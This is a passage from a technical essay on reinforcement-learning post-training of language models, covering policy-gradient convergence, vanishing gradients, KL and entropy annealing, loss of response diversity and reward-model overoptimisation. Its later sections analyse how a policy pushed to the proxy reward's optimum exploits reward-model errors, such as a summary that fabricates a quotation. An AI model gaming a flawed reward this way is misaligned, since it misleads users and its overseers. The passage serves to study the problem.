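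Regularisation gives limited help at the start of training. An entropy weight of 0.1 multiplies the initial rate of ordinary gradient ascent by only 2.4. A KL penalty has no effect at first, because the policy starts at the reference policy.

The problem can become much worse when decisions follow one another. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed problems in which softmax policy gradient needs at least about

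(1/η) |S|^(2^(c/(1−γ)))

steps, where η is the learning rate, |S| is the number of states, and c is a positive constant. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead matter, and it appears in an exponent of an exponent. As Cen and Chi state the result, it applies for γ above 0.96 and counts the steps needed to come within 0.15 of the best value in every state. The gradients are exact, the policy starts from a favourable point, and the starting states make exploration easy, so neither noise nor a poor start explains the slowness.

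This is a worst case, and nothing suggests that ordinary prompts resemble it. Li and colleagues treat it as a reason to change the update rule or add regularisation, and both can help. Natural policy gradient corrects each step for how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. Cen and Chi give its error after T steps from a uniform start as at most

(1/T) (log|A|/η + 1/(1 − γ)²)

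which doesn't depend on the number of states. In a table, this update is a form of mirror descent. For a large network, the exact correction involves a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter, so developers could only approximate it. The fast rates therefore belong to an update that PPO and GRPO do not perform exactly.

Gradients can also vanish when the policy's usual responses all score alike. Since the policy gradient is the average of (r − r̄)∇log π, where r̄ is the mean reward, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

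‖∇J‖ ≤ SD(r) √(E‖∇log π‖²)

The standard deviation SD(r) measures only the spread of rewards across responses the current policy produces. If one response in 22,000 earns 1 and the others earn 0, SD(r) is 0.007, however much the policy would gain by giving that response more often. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, credits Razin and colleagues with showing, in theory and experiments, that policy gradients can vanish when reward variance is low.

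A learned reward model rarely gives responses exactly the same score, so GRPO keeps updating the policy, but the updates may follow score differences that are mostly errors in the reward model.

### Weights shared by many responses

The annealing theorems apply to tabular policies, where training can change the policy in one state without affecting any other. In a neural network, each update changes the responses to many prompts, which can cause training to get stuck in ways that annealing does not fix.

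For example, suppose one parameter θ controls the answers to two prompts. The model answers the first correctly with probability 1/(1 + exp(θ)), for a reward of 1, and the second correctly with probability 1/(1 + exp(6 − θ)), for a reward of 2. At θ = 0, it gets the first prompt right half the time and the second 0.25% of the time. A large positive θ would bring the total reward close to 2. But at θ = 0 the first prompt contributes more to the gradient, so training lowers θ and the total approaches 1.

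Adding an entropy bonus for both prompts doesn't help. With a bonus of weight τ, the slope at θ = 2 is about −0.07 − 0.14τ, which is negative for every τ ≥ 0, so a run that starts at zero and takes small steps never gets past 2, however large the bonus is at first and however slowly it shrinks. With a separate parameter for each prompt, the same method would reach a total of 3. Cen and Chi note that even in the tabular case, an entropy bonus generally does not make the objective concave unless τ is unreasonably large.

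The usual reply is that large networks have enough parameters to treat prompts separately. Cheng and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a simplified model that first chooses a strategy and then an answer. The probabilities of both choices are softmax functions of fixed features, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer reached by a valid strategy. If the features of the training prompts are orthogonal, training at any fixed β > 0 converges exponentially fast to the tilted policy on every training prompt. They say the analysis extends to linearly independent features, but their experiments use 48,000 problems, so this would require at least 48,000 feature dimensions. Real training also changes the features, which the proof assumes are fixed.

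In the same model, lowering β can harm performance on prompts outside the training set. Suppose strategies A and B are both valid on most training prompts, but only A is valid on one prompt, whose features overlap with a new prompt's by 0.2. Once training has settled, that single difference multiplies the odds of A over B on the new prompt by about exp(0.2/β). At β = 0.05 the factor is 55, and at β = 0.001 it is about 10^87. If only B works on the new prompt, the policy trained with the smaller β will almost never use it.

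One of Cheng and colleagues' test problems shows a loss of this kind, though the cause is uncertain. The base model solved a programming task that requires an efficient algorithm in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, it failed all 1,024 attempts because every program it wrote was too slow. Its overall accuracy on the benchmark containing the task rose from 19.7% to 31.6%.

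Tomihari traces part of this interaction to the network's last layer, which multiplies a feature vector by a matrix to produce the logits. Rewarding a token in one context raises its logit in another in proportion to the inner product of the two contexts' feature vectors. These vectors tend to point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and 0.66 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. When the inner products are all positive, this part of the update raises the rewarded token's logit more than any other token's in every context.

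Tomihari argues that this makes the model more confident in whatever it samples. That is true of an update from a single rewarded sample, but if every token the policy could have sampled at that point earns the same reward, the updates average to exactly zero. Shared features therefore spread the effect of reward differences across contexts, but without such differences they don't make the policy more confident on average.

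A network may also be unable to represent the optimum. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens drawn from a vocabulary of three, which count as correct if the first and last tokens match. In his policy, the last token can depend only on the middle one. The filtered model spreads its probability over all nine correct sequences. At β = 0.2, gradient ascent put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on one sequence. Accuracy approached 100%, so this outcome would satisfy a theorem about expected reward even though nearly all the variety had gone.

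### Dependence on starting probabilities

When several responses tie for the highest reward, slowly reducing the KL penalty to zero keeps their probabilities in the same ratio as in the reference model. Cheng and colleagues prove this for the valid strategies on each training prompt, but they take the penalty coefficient β to zero only after training has converged at each β, so their result does not establish how fast β can fall during a run.

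For training without a KL term, they state that the policy collapses to the valid strategies with the largest initial probability. They state this in a single sentence, outside their theorems, but a short calculation confirms it for a table of separate logits with exact gradients. Let w be the exponential of a response's logit. For a correct response with reward 1, the logit grows at a rate π(y)(1 − J), where J is the current accuracy. Since π(y) is w divided by the sum of all the weights,

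d(1/w)/dt = −(1 − J) / (sum of all weights)

The right-hand side is the same for every correct response, so all their reciprocals 1/w fall by equal amounts. The most likely correct response starts with the smallest reciprocal, so only its reciprocal approaches zero. As training continues, its weight grows without limit while the weights of the other correct responses stay finite.

The table applies this to Dymetman's five-response example and shows how the probability of a correct answer is divided among the three correct responses.

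| Policy | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20% | 44% | 36% |
| KL penalty, limit as β vanishes | 20% | 44% | 36% |
| No penalty, at 99% accuracy | 4% | 79% | 17% |
| No penalty, at 99.99% accuracy | 0.2% | 98.6% | 1.2% |

The collapse comes from the update rule as well as the reward. Mirror descent multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded responses by the same factor, so it would keep their original proportions even without a penalty. Neural-network training does not exactly follow either mirror descent or the rule that produced the collapse, so the table indicates only the likely direction.

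Cheng and colleagues' classification of solution methods gives the calculation mixed support. Reinforcement learning reduced the average number of methods per question from 3.24 to 2.66. For one programming question, the base model used binary search in eight of 16 responses, compared pairs of numbers in nested loops in six, and used another method in two. The trained model used binary search in all 16, as the calculation predicts. For another question, the base model compared pairs directly in all 16 responses, but the trained model used binary search in 11. The calculation treats each prompt separately, so it cannot explain this change, though learning from other prompts could.

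Path dependence also gives one argument for annealing. Dymetman repeated the three-token experiment with a policy that could represent the filtered model exactly. When he started from the base model with a small β, the steep early gain in accuracy still drove the policy toward a single sequence. Starting from a policy already trained with a larger β greatly reduced this collapse. Lowering β in stages would also start each stage from such a policy, so here it preserves variety that a small constant β would lose. The experiment has only 27 possible sequences, exact gradients and a reward with no errors, so it supports annealing only where a smaller β is the right final value.

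Even a slow schedule can favour some optimal choices over others. A vanishing entropy bonus, for example, favours first moves that have more optimal continuations. Jhaveri and colleagues remove this preference by estimating values with a smaller regularisation weight σ than the weight τ used to choose actions, and letting σ/τ go to zero. A move with three optimal continuations then has an advantage of only σ log 3 over a move with one, which becomes negligible after division by τ, so both moves end up equally likely under a uniform reference. They prove that policies chosen this way converge under their coverage assumption. Without separate weights, policies are known to converge in finite problems, but their convergence is poorly understood beyond them because dividing by a shrinking τ magnifies small differences in value.

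### An optimum of the wrong reward

If all the other assumptions held and a schedule brought the policy to the exact optimum of the proxy reward, the policy in the three-summary example would always fabricate a quotation. Its gold reward would be −2, compared with 0.75 under the best constant KL coefficient. The theorems treat the shortfall in proxy reward as a bias to remove, but here that shortfall keeps the policy away from the fabricated summary.

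The theorems would carry over to true quality if the reward model were accurate on every response. If its score never differed from the gold reward by more than ε, the response it scored highest would have a gold reward within 2ε of the best possible. But preference training controls only the average error. In the example, the largest error is 4, so the guarantee is useless because it allows a loss of 8.

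Larger searches also tend to find larger errors in the reward model. If each response had an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s, the largest among N responses would be about s√(2 log N). That is 3.7s for 1,000 responses and 107s for all the 500-token strings counted earlier. Real reward models give similar responses similar scores, so their errors aren't independent and the second figure is not a realistic estimate. Still, a search that is guaranteed to find the best of all possible strings is exposed to all of the reward model's errors.

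Lowering β makes the policy more sensitive to the reward model's errors. An error of 0.1 in the gap between two responses' scores changes their relative odds by a factor of 7.4 at β = 0.05 and 22,000 at β = 0.01.

The slow progress that weakens the theorems can protect true quality. If each of the three summaries has its own logit and the policy is trained on the proxy reward with exact gradients and no penalty, the accurate summary starts with a probability of 0.299 and gains probability quickly, while the fabricated one starts at 0.001 and barely changes. The accurate summary's probability exceeds 99% after about 60 units of time and stays there until roughly 35,000 units, when the fabricated summary takes over. Under mirror descent, the policy would give the fabricated summary 98.7% of the time after 10 units.

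For most of that run, the gold reward is close to 1, well above that of any KL-penalised optimum. The result depends on the good response being common and the flaw being rare, and a developer who can't measure gold reward wouldn't know when the safe period ends. Real policies do reach exploitable responses, as the overoptimisation experiments show. The calculation mainly shows that the choice of update rule can matter more than the schedule, and that a method with a faster convergence guarantee may reach the reward model's errors sooner.

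### Guarantees that can still be useful

A developer rarely needs the best of all possible responses. It would be enough to do about as well as the better responses that the pretrained model already gives. The argument behind the KL bias bound proves this for the penalised optimum. Since π* maximises the penalised objective, every other policy π′ satisfies

E_π*[r] ≥ E_π′[r] − β KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

If π′ is best-of-1,000 sampling, its divergence is about 5.9 nats, so at β = 0.05 the optimal policy scores at most 0.3 lower than π′. If π′ is the reference restricted to its best 1% of responses, the optimal policy scores at most 0.23 lower. These guarantees don't depend on vocabulary size or response length. They cover any alternative close to the reference, where pretraining has already concentrated the probability.

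The inequality describes the ideal optimum. The proof that training reaches this optimum covers restricted models, such as that of Cheng and colleagues, with fixed features, independent prompts and exact gradients. The inequality also applies to the proxy reward rather than the true reward. The χPO guarantee of Huang and colleagues applies to the true reward, but it assumes that the set of candidate policies is rich enough and that the optimiser minimises the training loss.

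Both results use a fixed β. They support keeping the policy close to a good reference policy, but neither gives a rate for decreasing β.
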